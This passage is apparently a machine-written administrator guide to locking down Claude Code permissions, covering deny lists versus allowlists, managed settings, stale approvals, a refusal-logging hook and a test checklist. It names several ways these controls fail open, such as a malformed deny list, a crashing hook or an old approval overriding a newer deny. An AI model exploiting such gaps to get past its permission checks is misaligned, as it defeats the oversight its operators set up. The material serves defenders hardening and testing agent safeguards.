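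The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* gives the general rule: "Deny lists fail open and allowlists fail closed." For example, an invalid list of forbidden MCP servers blocks none of them. Claude Code partly makes up for this in managed settings, where it withholds the allow rules written beside a deny or ask list while it can't read that list.

Failing closed means that one malformed policy file stops every Claude Code session on the machine, so administrators should try a new policy on one computer before sending it to the others.

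### Keeping the rules current

After every update, the owner should compare the tool list with the saved inventory and repeat the probe tests, because an update can change the fallback verdict without adding a tool.

Saved approvals need regular review, which the owner can do in `/permissions`. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code saved approvals in the folder where the session started. It still reads those older files along with the current file at the top of the repository, so a session started in one of those folders can still use an approval that the owner thinks they deleted.

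Joshi says a harness should prevent an old "always allow" from overriding a newer deny rule. The reviewer can test this by permanently approving the probe, adding a deny rule for it, and asking the agent to call it again. Claude Code should refuse the call.

Organisations should put the rules that everyone must follow in managed settings and lock them with `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. The lock makes Claude Code ignore all employees' own permission rules, including deny and ask rules, so the administrator has to copy any that matter into the managed file. Administrators can also deploy the hook through managed settings, where a project's `disableAllHooks` setting can't turn it off. They should set `disableBypassPermissionsMode` and, if they want refusals rather than a classifier's judgement, `disableAutoMode`.

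If an organisation delivers policy in several ways, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others. It shows no warning, but `/status` lists the skipped sources. LangChain designed its coding agent to combine deny lists from different levels, because letting a user's list replace a managed one would fail open.

Refusals need a log, or nobody will notice a permission that someone forgot to grant. Claude Code can run a hook on its `PermissionDenied` event, but that event covers only refusals in auto mode. The owner's script can record the others that it makes, just before it exits with code 2:

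```python
    with open("/var/log/agent/refused.log", "a") as log:
        log.write(f"{call['tool_name']} {call.get('permission_mode')}\n")
```

If the disk is full or the log isn't writable, these lines crash the script with code 1, and the call can go ahead. The `onFailure` setting prevents that. The log leaves out the arguments because they may contain private data. Someone should read the log weekly and decide whether each tool that keeps appearing belongs on the list. A hook on the `ConfigChange` event can also record when a settings file changes during a session.

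### Checklist

The expected results are for a Claude Code installation that should refuse unnamed tools, with the hook in place.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Allow the probe and call it | A line appears in the probe log |
| Remove the rule and call it in each mode | No new line, and the transcript shows a refusal |
| Call it from a subagent | Refusal |
| Call it from a scripted run, with and without `dontAsk` | Refusal, and the run doesn't wait |
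| Request one click on a disposable machine | The counter stays at zero |
| Make one harmless call against each important deny rule | Refusal |
| Run `claude doctor` | No dropped rules or files |
| Run `/status` from an employee's account | The managed policy appears, with no unexpected skipped source |
| Make the hook crash, then request a file read | Refusal that mentions `onFailure` |
| Approve the probe permanently, then deny it | Refusal |
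| Compare the tool list with the inventory | Every new tool has a decision |
| Review `/permissions` | Someone can justify every allow rule |
| Open the refusal log | It contains the probe's refusals |
| Remove the probe and its rules | Neither the tool list nor `/permissions` mentions it |
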